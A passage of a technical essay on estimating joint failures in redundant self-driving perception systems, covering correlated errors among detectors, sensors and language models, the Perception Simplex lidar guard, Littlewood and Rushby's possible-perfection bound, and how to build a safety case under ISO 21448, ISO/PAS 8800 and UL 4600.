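Version 20 failed every time version 8 did, so this pair reached the upper limit and version 20 would have been useless as a backup for version 8. Versions 6 and 22 failed almost independently. A measurement on one pair is therefore a poor guide to another, even when both pairs come from the same development process.

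The programmers made similar mistakes. Four of them compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is mathematically equivalent but goes wrong when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two ways, with the angle between them either zero or 180 degrees. About half of the faults involved two or more programs. When Knight and Leveson asked which parts of the task were hardest, the programmers gave surprisingly similar answers, which fits the idea that some inputs are hard for everyone.

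The experiment was controversial. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some supporters of multi-version software of misrepresenting their work. They had acknowledged that the result might not extend to other applications. The programs were only 327 to 1,004 lines long, and most of the programmers had less than a year's experience outside their degree courses. But the version by the most experienced real-time programmer also shared several faults with others, so inexperience is not a full explanation.

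### Pairs of object detectors

In *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, Nagao and Machida (2026) compared seven object detectors on 2,000 camera images from a driving simulator. They counted missed objects and detections that matched no object as errors. For each of the 21 possible pairs of detectors, they reported coverage, the average share of items in an image that at least one detector gets right, and certainty, the average share that both get right. The items are the real objects in the image plus any false detections by either detector.

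They don't publish each detector's error rate within a pair, but the two figures are enough for a good estimate. Subtracting coverage from 1 gives the errors that both detectors make, and subtracting certainty from 1 gives the errors that at least one makes. Adding these two shares counts every shared error twice and every other error once, just as adding the detectors' separate error rates would:

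e₁ + e₂ = (1 − coverage) + (1 − certainty)

For YOLOv8n and RT-DETR, coverage is 0.9041 and certainty is 0.7255, so the detectors' error rates add up to 9.59% + 27.45% = 37.04%. YOLOv8n's error rate is 19.4% when tested alone, which leaves about 17.6% for RT-DETR. The detectors fail together 9.6% of the time, compared with the 3.4% (0.194 × 0.176) expected if their errors were independent.

| Pair | Sum of the two error rates | Shared errors if independent | Actual shared errors |
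|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n and YOLOv5n | 40.6% | 4.1% | 15.6% |
| YOLOv8n and RT-DETR | 37.0% | 3.4% | 9.6% |
| FCOS and SSD | 39.3% | At most 3.9% | 7.1% |

Dividing the sum differently between the two detectors can't explain the gap. For a fixed sum, the product is largest when the two rates are equal, and this maximum is only 3.4% for the RT-DETR pair and 4.1% for the YOLOv5n pair. In all 21 pairs, the shared errors were between 1.8 and 4.1 times the maximum expected if the two detectors' errors were independent.

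The choice of partner strongly affected how many errors two detectors shared. RT-DETR was right on roughly half of the items that YOLOv8n got wrong (correlation about 0.4), while YOLOv5n, from the same detector family as YOLOv8n, was right on only a fifth (correlation about 0.7). FCOS and SSD shared the fewest errors of any pair, although SSD had the lowest average precision of the five detectors for which Nagao and Machida report individual scores.

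Each added detector helped less than the one before. The share of items that every detector got wrong was 9.6% with two detectors, 6.8% with three, 5.0% with four and 4.4% with five. If five detectors each erred independently on a fifth of the items, all five would be wrong on only 0.03% of them.

Extra cameras were a weaker source of diversity than different detectors. When Nagao and Machida ran YOLOv8n on images from five cameras spread over 1.2 metres, it got 9.7% of the items wrong in all five views. Two different detectors gave almost the same result with one camera.

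The errors in these figures include false detections as well as misses, so the figures are not joint miss rates. For example, if both detectors mistake the same shadow for a car, that counts as a shared error. The published figures don't separate the two kinds of error.

The denominators also differ between pairs, because each false detection by YOLOv8n's partner adds an item to the total. YOLOv8n's error rate within a pair is therefore somewhat below 19.4%, and the 9.6% and 15.6% are shares of different totals. However, RT-DETR's false detections can enlarge the total by only about a tenth, too little to explain the difference between the pairs.

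### Glare that affects camera and lidar together

Using different types of sensor removes some common causes of failure but not all. Cameras and lidar both detect light, so a strong light, such as another car's high beam, can overexpose the camera image and saturate the lidar's detectors at the same time. Saturation shortens the lidar's range and leaves fewer points in its data.

Tian, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems*, simulated such faults in Apollo, Baidu's self-driving software, which combines camera and lidar data. They counted safety violations, such as collisions and running red lights, that occurred only when a fault was present. Across 100 scenarios, mist on the camera lens caused an average of only 0.2 violations and dust only 1.8, partly because the lidar could compensate. An overexposed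 camera alone caused 28.1, and strong light on the lidar alone caused 65.7. Violations became significantly more frequent when the light affected both sensors.

The researchers then shone a powerful flashlight at a real vehicle running Apollo, with cardboard boxes in place of other road users. They repeated scenarios in which strong light had caused a violation in simulation, and 92% of these violations recurred. Violations caused by faults in a single sensor recurred at average rates between 60% and 82%. All the scenarios had already failed in simulation, so these percentages don't show how often strong light would cause a violation on the road.

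The violation counts also do not measure how often both sensors miss an object. For example, turning only the lidar out of alignment caused 95 violations, and misaligning both sensors caused 95.9. The lidar fault already caused a violation in almost every scenario, so the count had little room to rise.

An invented example shows how a brief common cause can produce most joint misses. Suppose strong light is present 1% of the time. The camera misses 2% of objects normally and 50% in strong light, and the lidar misses 1% normally and 30% in strong light. Overall, the camera misses 2.5% and the lidar 1.3%, and multiplying these rates gives a joint miss rate of 0.03%. If the misses are independent within each condition, the true joint rate is 0.17%, more than five times as high, and 88% of joint misses occur in strong light.

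### Repeated readings by one model

A system that reads its input twice with the same model also depends on the two readings making independent errors. Xu and Wang (2026), in *Practice in Text, Act in Pixels*, tested this with vision-language models, which process images and text. The models had to list everything visible on a simulated phone screen, and most of their mistakes were missed elements. When Qwen3-VL-4B misread an element in one session, it misread the same element in another session 73.2% of the time, compared with the 30.9% expected if errors occurred independently at the same rates.

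Making the model choose its words partly at random barely helped: 61.1% of misreadings recurred, against an expected 29.8%. A larger model from the same family repeated 77.7% of its misreadings. For InternVL3-8B, from another family, the rate was closer to the expected one, at 89.7% against 77.6%, because it missed most elements anyway.

The result also matters for testing a system with artificial misses. Xu and Wang built practice environments that injected errors at the reader's measured rates but chose new ones each session. The overall success rate was about right, but the environments were worse than a second run with the real reader at predicting which tasks would fail. A simulation that gives a detector independent misses at the correct average rate probably has the same weakness, because it never leaves one object undetected for a whole approach.

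Different models can also find the same inputs hard. Hong, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *VLMs Trace Without Tracking*, asked six vision-language models to follow one wire among several that never crossed. In every model, between 40% and 54% of the errors were jumps to a neighbouring wire. In a second task, which used a spiral, moving the turns closer together cut GPT-5.4's accuracy from 94.7% to 20.3% and Gemini 3 Flash's from 96.0% to 48.3%, while people still got 98.6% right.

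Loose and tight spirals are a real example of varying difficulty. In a test with equal numbers of each, GPT-5.4 would fail on 42.5% of the images and Gemini 3 Flash on 27.9%. Multiplying these rates gives a joint failure rate of 11.8%, but even if the models failed independently within each group, both would fail on 20.7% of all the images. Hong and colleagues don't report whether the models failed on the same images, so the real overlap could be higher or lower.

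Text-only language models often agree when they are wrong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third for random choices. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even across companies and architectures. Choosing a checker from another model family helps little. Gorbett and colleagues used the internal activity of pairs of models to judge whether statements were true. With one method of reading that activity, using models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Lowering the correlation has a limited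 effect because part of the joint error in the formula is the product of the individual error rates, which stays the same.

### Counting joint misses by class

It may seem possible to estimate the joint misses without labels, from how often the channels disagree. Biologists estimate the size of an animal population in a similar way, by catching animals twice and counting how many appear in both catches. Applied to two channels, the estimate is

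objects that both miss ≈ (reported only by A × reported only by B) ÷ reported by both

Suppose there are 1,000 objects, channel A misses 100 and channel B misses 50. If the misses are independent, A alone reports 45 objects, B alone reports 95, and both report 855. The estimated number of objects that both miss is 45 × 95 ÷ 855 = 5, which is correct. But if A also misses all 50 objects that B misses, A alone reports none, B alone reports 50, and both report 900. The estimate is then zero, although both channels miss 50 objects. The method fails when the overlap is greatest because it assumes independence.

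Contradictions can reveal some shared errors without labels. If two language models both accept "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72", they share a mistake. But this check can't detect two perception channels missing the same red car, because both report an empty road and nothing contradicts those reports.

Developers need labelled data, and for each object they need to record whether each channel reported it in time for the car to brake. They can then count how many objects in each class both channels missed. For example, both channels might have trouble with overturned trucks.

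| Class | Objects | Camera misses | Lidar misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overturned trucks | 50 | 45 | 42 | 40 |
| Everything else | 19,950 | 399 | 399 | 8 |
| All objects | 20,000 | 444 | 441 | 48 |

Both channels miss the same object in only 0.24% of cases overall, but in 80% of cases for overturned trucks. Little of this overlap on trucks is due to correlation within the class. The correlation for overturned trucks is about 0.4, but independent misses would still leave about 38 trucks that both channels miss, compared with the actual 40. The danger comes from the channels' high miss rates for trucks, which alone guarantee that both miss at least 74% of them. If both missed every truck, the correlation would be undefined because neither channel's result would vary.

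Developers can reduce the work by starting from one channel's misses. They collect labelled objects that the camera missed, find the share that the lidar also missed, and multiply that share by the camera's miss rate. If the camera misses one object in 10,000, collecting 300 misses takes about 3 million labelled objects. If the lidar detected all 300, the developer could say with 95% confidence that it misses at most 1% of what the camera misses. Assuming the camera's miss rate is known, this limits the joint miss rate to one in a million, which is still 100 times the rate in the opening claim.

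As in any test on recordings, the labels must include the objects that the channels miss. The calculation also has to be repeated for each class, since an average over all of the camera's misses could include very few overturned trucks. If a class has only 50 examples, the joint miss rate could still be as high as 6% even when the test finds no joint misses.

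## Adding a simpler obstacle check and stating what may be claimed

If two detectors both miss overturned trucks, a third detector with similar training may miss them too. A guard that checks only for solid objects in the car's path has a better chance of detecting them. It doesn't have to identify the truck, because the car should brake for any large solid object. Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022) designed a lidar guard of this kind in *Perception Simplex* and calculated how large an object has to be, and how slowly the car has to drive, for the guard to prevent a collision.

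The name refers to Simplex, an older control-engineering design in which a simple, reliable controller takes over when a complex one malfunctions. Bansal and colleagues reviewed four fatal crashes with public investigation reports. In three, the car's software had failed to detect a truck, a trailer or a crash barrier, and the fourth was the Tempe crash. *Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing* (2023) applies the same design to air taxis.

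### From laser echoes to a brake command

The main system in Perception Simplex is Baidu's Apollo. The guard runs alongside it and uses Depth Clustering, a lidar program that relies on geometry and needs no training. The guard works as follows:

1. In each direction, the lidar measures a column of distances, one for each beam. The lowest beam has to hit the road.
2. The program goes up the column and calculates the slope of the line between each point and the next.
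3. If the slope changes by more than 10 degrees, the program treats the upper point, and everything above it, as part of an obstacle.
4. It groups neighbouring obstacle points and draws a box around each group.
5. It checks whether the main system's object list covers each box. If so, the guard does nothing.
6. If not, it calculates whether the car could hit the obstacle before it could stop. If so, the guard brakes.

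Suppose an overturned truck lies 40 metres ahead of a lidar that is 1.8 metres above the road and has beams 0.2 degrees apart. One beam hits the road at 39.6 metres, and the next hits the truck 12 centimetres above the road. The line between these points rises at about 19 degrees, so the program marks the second point as an obstacle. The third beam hits the truck 14 centimetres higher, which confirms a vertical surface. This result doesn't depend on the truck's colour or on what a training set contains.

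Intel's lidar monitor uses the same principle. Perception Simplex adds the braking decision and a proof of what the method can detect.

### Limits on size, range and speed

Bansal and colleagues proved that, on flat ground, the program detects an upright object if at least two beams hit it. One beam is enough if the line from the last road point to the object rises by more than 10 degrees. The beams spread out with distance, so the smallest object the program is certain to detect gets larger farther away.

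The car also has to stop in time. If it starts braking after a delay of L seconds and then slows by a metres per second squared, the highest speed from which it can stop within D metres is

v = √(a²L² + 2aD) − aL

The table shows both rules applied to the lidar in the truck example, with measurements 0.136 degrees apart horizontally. The dry-road column uses the values that Bansal and colleagues chose, a deceleration of 7.5 and a delay of 0.01 seconds. The wet-road column uses a deceleration of 4 and a delay of half a second.

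| Distance | Smallest height the guard always detects | Smallest width | Top speed, dry road | Top speed, wet road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 12 cm | 5 cm | 62 km/h | 39 km/h |
| 40 m | 25 cm | 9 cm | 88 km/h | 58 km/h |
| 75 m | 49 cm | 18 cm | 120 km/h | 81 km/h |

The guard is reliable for objects 12 centimetres tall only within 20 metres, so a developer who wants protection from them must limit the car to 62 kilometres per hour, even on a dry road.

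Bansal and colleagues tested the guard in a simulator with a coarser lidar, whose 32 beams were about 1.3 degrees apart on average. The lidar had a range of 100 metres, but their speed limit of 17.7 metres per second (64 kilometres per hour) implies that the guard was certain to detect the back of a car, 75 centimetres tall, only within about 21 metres. At 50 kilometres per hour, a car needs about 13 metres to stop, so it would stop about 8 metres short of the red car. If the delay were half a second, however, the limit would fall to 52 kilometres per hour.

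The evaluation used 2,400 simulations in three set-ups. In one, the obstacle was removed from the main system's output. Below the speed limit, outcomes matched those of another set-up in which the car braked from the first moment, which is the best possible result. Above the limit, the guard allowed more collisions than immediate braking did.

They also tested the lidar program on 16 clear-weather scenes recorded by Waymo. These contained 7,565 labelled obstacles that posed a risk of collision, counted frame by frame. The automatic scoring accepted 7,402 detections and flagged 163 possible misses. The researchers inspected these by hand and concluded that none was a real miss, attributing 153 to inaccurate labels and 10 to a single vehicle that the program had split into two boxes. The result is encouraging, but many of the 7,565 obstacles were the same object in successive frames, and the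 test couldn't reveal a miss if the object had no label.

Fog reduces the limits sharply. The researchers' rule of thumb is that haze cuts a lidar's range to a tenth and dense fog cuts it to a hundredth. A range of 100 metres would shrink to 10 metres in haze, which lowers the speed limit to 44 kilometres per hour. In dense fog it would shrink to 1 metre, and the method would not work at all because the simulated lidar's lowest beam hits the road 3.9 metres away.

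The proof covers the step that separates obstacles from the road, but not the later steps that group points and filter out noise, which could discard a small object.

### Objects and hazards that the guard misses

A guard like this can detect objects of a class that nobody thought of, if they are solid, large enough and reflective. It still misses a thin chain hanging between two beams, a box below the height limit and a black car that returns no echo. A radar guard might detect the black car, but it would need its own analysis of what radar misses.

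The speed limit guarantees safety only for obstacles that are stationary or moving away. A car approaching from the side may enter the path too late for braking to help, or hit the self-driving car after it has stopped. Ordinary emergency braking has a similar weakness. Bloomfield and Rushby report that in tests by the American Automobile Association, it was somewhat effective against rear-end collisions and useless against sideways collisions at intersections.

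Some hazards aren't solid objects in the path, so the geometry of the road doesn't trigger the guard to brake. Flood water lies flat, a red light hangs above the road, and the signs closing a freeway ramp may stand beside the ramp.

Perception Simplex also does not respond to objects that the main system detects but misjudges. In an example from Bansal and colleagues, a deer jumps in front of the car. The guard brakes if the main system fails to detect the deer, but releases the brakes once the main system detects it, even if the car then hits the deer, because hitting it may be safer than swerving into traffic. By the same rule, the guard would not have stopped the Waymo car that detected a utility pole and gave it a low damage score. A guard that brakes for every obstacle, whether or not the main system has detected it, would cover such cases, but it would also brake for every cardboard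 box that the main system had correctly judged harmless.

### Either channel, both, or a majority

A guard needs its own source of information about obstacles, because any check that uses the main system's world model will miss objects that are missing from that model. Bloomfield and Rushby make this criticism of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, Mobileye's rules for keeping a safe distance from other road users, and of two similar proposals, one of which checks planned movements against Chinese traffic law.

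The developer then has to decide how many channels must report an obstacle before the car brakes. Suppose a car has a camera detector, a lidar detector and a guard. Each misses 1% of objects and reports a false obstacle once per 1,000 kilometres of clear road, and their errors are independent. The last column shows the results if the guard can detect red cars but neither detector can.

| The car brakes if an obstacle is reported by | Share of objects missed | Distance between false stops | Share of red cars missed |
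|---|---|---|---|
| Any channel | 1 in 1 million | 330 km | 1% |
| At least two channels | 1 in 3,400 | 330,000 km | 100% |
| All three channels | 1 in 34 | 1 billion km | 100% |

A majority vote does not protect against a fault shared by two channels, because those channels outvote the guard every time, much as the two frozen vanes on the Airbus A321 led the flight computers to reject the working one. The guard therefore has to be able to brake on its own.

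An incident in February 2005 shows what can happen when a separate monitor's warning depends on the state of the main system. An Airbus A340 was flying from Hong Kong to London when two of its engines stopped because their fuel tanks were empty. Other tanks held plenty of fuel, but the computer that controlled the pumping could not transmit its commands. A separate unit monitored the fuel levels and could generate a warning, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored this unit unless both main fuel computers had failed. By the warning computer's criteria, they had not. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, think this rule was probably meant to avoid false alarms. The investigators recommended letting the separate unit trigger the warning at any time.

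An independent guard will sometimes brake when there is no danger. A guard that checks the road ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour. If one check in a million produces a false alarm, the car brakes hard for nothing about once every 28 hours. Littlewood and Rushby note that failures to act matter only when there is a real danger, but false activations can occur at any time. Their formula for total risk therefore adds the risk from false activations separately. An unnecessary shutdown of a nuclear power station is expensive but safe, whereas unnecessary braking on a freeway can cause a rear-end collision.

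### A middle layer to reduce emergency stops

Nuclear power stations have several layers of protection, which Bloomfield and Rushby suggest as a pattern for cars. The ordinary control system runs the plant efficiently. A limitation system intervenes if the plant approaches its safety limits, but keeps it running. A shutdown system stops the plant if it exceeds them, and the safety claim depends only on this system.

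In a car, the middle layer could be a second learned perception system that builds a simpler model of the road. Bloomfield and Rushby describe an object that the main system takes for a cardboard box and plans to drive over. At close range, the emergency guard detects an unidentified obstruction and brakes hard. The middle layer could have detected the obstruction earlier and moved the car into another lane. Ordinary testing can show whether adding the middle layer makes emergency stops rare enough to tolerate.

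The layers have to be designed together. If the main system plans a safe manoeuvre that passes close to another car, the guard may still brake, so the main system has to take a less efficient route.

Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest using several guards for different conditions, such as one for city traffic and one for highways, with a program to select the right one. This could reduce false alarms, but the selector becomes critical to safety because a mistake could switch off the guard the car needs.

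### Two complete perception systems

Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems, has built one development car that drives on cameras alone and another that drives on radar and lidar alone. Its self-driving system combines these two subsystems. According to Mobileye's *True Redundancy*, each subsystem detects everything around the car and builds a full world model, whereas many other companies merge the sensors' data into a single model.

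Mobileye argues that the probability of missing a critical object is the product of the two subsystems' separate probabilities, which would greatly reduce the testing required. Suppose the target is one dangerous miss per 100 million hours. A developer who tests a merged system needs about 300 million hours without a miss to reach 95% confidence. If the subsystems fail independently, each needs to achieve only one miss per 10,000 hours, which takes about 30,000 hours to show. These figures match Mobileye's comparison between hundreds of millions of hours and tens of thousands. Mobileye's *AV safety demands true redundancy* adds that the company can validate later updates to each subsystem on the smaller amount of data.

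The reduction in testing depends entirely on the two subsystems failing independently. If the radar-lidar subsystem misses 1% of what the camera subsystem misses, the joint rate is one miss per million hours, 100 times the target. Testing each subsystem separately would not reveal this. Bloomfield and Rushby's general objection applies here: confirming independence at such low rates would take as much joint testing as the argument is meant to avoid. Mobileye's pages give no measurements of joint misses.

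The design still has advantages. Radar and lidar don't share a camera's difficulty with colour, and if one subsystem breaks down, the other can keep driving. Complete subsystems are also better suited to catching each other's misses than sensors that each cover different objects. But the argument supports "safer than one subsystem" much better than it supports a particular number.

In *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture*, Ferreira and Fallahi (2026) combine the contributions of several sensors with a similar product. They state that their result is not a probability and that common causes need a separate model. They also check coverage in each direction separately, so a design can fail because of one weak side even if its overall coverage is good.

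### A guard that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby found a case in which multiplication is justified without assuming that two channels fail independently. Their work grew out of the protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. The system's main channel had about 100,000 lines of code and was required to fail no more than once in 1,000 demands, where a demand is an occasion when the system has to act. The backup was hard-wired and so simple that it might have had no design faults.

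For the simple channel, they replaced the failure rate with the probability that it has any fault. They call a channel perfect if it never fails on any demand, however long it is in use. The bound is then

P(both fail) ≤ P(main channel fails) × P(guard is imperfect)

The proof starts from the fact that both channels can fail only if the guard is imperfect. In that case, Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst, which is that the guard fails whenever the main channel does. Whether the guard has a flaw is settled before any particular demand arises, so knowing that it has one doesn't change the chance that the main channel fails on that demand. The probability that both fail is therefore at most the probability that the guard is imperfect multiplied by the probability that the main channel fails.

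Suppose the main channel fails once in 1,000 demands (10⁻³) and the guard has a 1 in 100 chance (10⁻²) of being imperfect. Imagine that 100 teams each build a guard by the same process, and that 99 of the guards are perfect and one is flawed. Over a million demands, the main channel fails 1,000 times. A system with a perfect guard never fails, and the system with the flawed guard fails at most 1,000 times. The average across the 100 systems is at most 10 failures per million demands, or 10⁻⁵.

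This average is taken over two possibilities for the whole fleet. Because a manufacturer installs the same guard in every car, there is a 99% chance that the guard never fails in any of them and a 1% chance that it fails in every car as often as once in 1,000 demands.

Littlewood and Rushby then add a probability, C, for causes that could defeat both channels, such as a misunderstood safety requirement. British nuclear regulators recommend claiming no less than 10⁻⁵ for such causes. The full bound is

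C + (1 − C) × 10⁻³ × 10⁻² ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁵

or one failure in 50,000 demands. Improving either channel can at best halve this figure, because the other half comes from common causes.

The argument needs several conditions:

- Either channel must be able to make the system safe on its own.
- The channels must share as little as possible, and C must cover whatever they do share.
- The guard's safety requirement must be right. A guard proved to detect everything taller than 75 centimetres is not perfect if the car also has to stop for smaller objects.
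- The main channel's failure rate must come from tests that represent real use and have correct ground truth. Littlewood and Rushby consider this feasible down to about 10⁻⁴.
- The probability of imperfection must rest mainly on analysis, such as a mathematical proof that the program does what it should. They consider values between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ credible.

If the guard fails even once in its final tests, it is not perfect, and the developer has to replace it. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017), in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, note that a long run without failures is weaker evidence of perfection than it seems, because a very small failure rate would explain it equally well. In the worst case, even an endless run of successes need not increase confidence in perfection. The researchers therefore also allow a "quasi-perfect" guard, whose failure rate is below a tiny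 value ε. This adds at most ε to the bound, so an ε of 10⁻⁶ would raise a bound of 10⁻⁵ to at most 1.1 × 10⁻⁵.

A car's lidar guard misses thin chains, so its probability of imperfection across all hazards is 1, and the bound is no better than the main channel's failure rate. The argument becomes useful only if the developer restricts it to objects that the guard should always detect. Suppose that 5% of the main channel's misses involve objects outside the guard's limits. These misses add 5 × 10⁻⁵, raising the total from 2 × 10⁻⁵ to about 7 × 10⁻⁵. Extending the guard's coverage would then improve safety more than making it more nearly perfect.

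### How much trust learned perception can earn

In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) write that developers should treat learned components, including perception, as "untrusted black boxes" and check them from outside, because critical systems need far lower failure rates than testing can show. Showing a rate of one failure per billion hours by testing alone would take about 115,000 years.

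Without other information, a system that has run for n hours without failing has about an even chance of running for another n. For conventional software, engineers can support a stronger claim by examining the design. If they are 95% confident before testing that it has no faults, the same n hours without failure make another 10n likely. Nobody understands a large neural network well enough to have that confidence in it before testing.

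On the other view, evidence about a trained component's data, training and performance can justify confidence in it. Mobileye argues that perception is well suited to this because there is a clear right answer to whether a car is ahead, so errors are easy to count. It tests its detectors on recordings drawn from billions of miles of customers' driving. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) provide templates for using real and simulated trials, and the quality of a learned sensor's development, to argue that the sensor is adequate. Bloomfield contributed to both lines of work, which suggests that the views are compatible, and Bloomfield and Rushby describe a spectrum between them.

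The low-trust view is stronger for missed classes, because errors are easy to count only when somebody has labelled the objects. Even billions of miles of recordings won't reveal a miss that nobody notices. But the low-trust view includes no conventional guard for a misread stop sign or a closed ramp, so evidence about the learned component may be all a developer has for those hazards. The possible-perfection argument uses both kinds of evidence, since tests can support a rate of 10⁻³ for the learned channel while analysis supports the guard.

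### Assembling the safety case

A safety case starts with a claim that is narrow enough to support. For the guard with the coarser lidar, it might read:

*On dry, level roads in clear weather, at up to 50 kilometres per hour, the car hits a stationary, reflective, solid object at least 75 centimetres tall and 40 centimetres wide on no more than one in 50,000 occasions when it has to stop for one.*

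The size and speed in the claim come from the guard's limits with a half-second braking delay, and the failure rate comes from Littlewood and Rushby's bound. The claim would also need a proof for the guard's grouping and filtering steps, and Bansal and colleagues have not provided one.

The developer then has to account for each fault on the list, including those outside this claim.

| Fault or hazard | Treatment | Evidence or measure | Remaining risk |
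|---|---|---|---|
| The main system never reports red cars | Testing rules it out | 300 approaches to different red cars without a miss | The system may still miss up to 1% of them |
| The main system misses a large solid object of a class nobody listed | The guard covers it | Proof of the size limits, plus tests | A flaw in the guard, or too high a speed |
| A wrong setting puts everything 3 metres too far left | A separate alignment check covers it | Comparison with surveyed landmarks | Offsets too small for the check |
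| Dense fog | Operating limits avoid it | The car stops driving when visibility falls | Fog that forms suddenly |
| Flooded roads and closed ramps | Operating limits reduce it | Flood warnings and notices of closures | Floods and closures without notice |
| A vehicle crosses from the side | Learned perception has to handle it | Tests that count joint misses | Classes that every channel misses |
| A thin chain hangs across a driveway | The developer accepts it | Low speed on driveways | Collisions at low speed |

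The alignment fault needs its own row because the guard may have the same fault. If the guard's lidar also wrongly places a stopped car in the next lane, the guard won't brake.

To justify accepting a risk, the developer also has to estimate how often the event will happen and how much harm it will do. A chain is a small risk to a car moving at walking pace. But a person lying on the road may be lower than the guard's limit, and low speed alone would not make missing them acceptable.

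Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues recommend recording reasons to doubt a claim, which they call defeaters, next to the claim itself. One defeater for the guard is that its noise filter might remove a real object. The developer can answer it by extending the proof to the filter, testing objects near the size limit, or narrowing the claim. If none of these works, the defeater stays in the safety case, where a reviewer can find it.

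Some claims can be checked after release. Bloomfield and Rushby describe safety performance indicators, measurements that show whether the assumptions behind a safety case still hold. A useful indicator here is how often the guard detects a real obstacle that the main system has missed. If the safety case assumes one miss in 1,000 and the logs show one in 200, the assumption is wrong even if the guard has prevented every collision. The saved recordings may also show what the missed objects have in common.

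### What the standards ask

ISO 21448, published in 2022, distinguishes hazardous situations that developers know about from those they don't. Developers have to evaluate the known ones and reduce their risk, search for unknown ones, and argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. The standard leaves it to them to justify what counts as acceptable. Bloomfield and Rushby note that the search often involves massive but incomplete experiments, and that critics want to add mathematical methods that can cover every case within a defined context.

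Common causes of failure fall mainly under ISO 26262. If a design relies on two elements being independent, developers have to analyse what could make them fail together.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends both standards to AI components in road vehicles. It calls for safety requirements for the component, suitable data, testing, an assurance argument and monitoring after release. A class missing from the training data or labels is therefore a safety issue, and developers should check for such gaps.

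UL 4600 applies to autonomous products as a whole and requires a safety case. It sets goals and leaves the choice of methods to the developer. Its extensive requirements for safety performance indicators help to reveal hazards that nobody anticipated. If the safety case relies on redundancy, it must also address failures that could affect the redundant parts together. UL 4600 went through three editions between 2020 and 2023, so a safety case should name the edition it follows.
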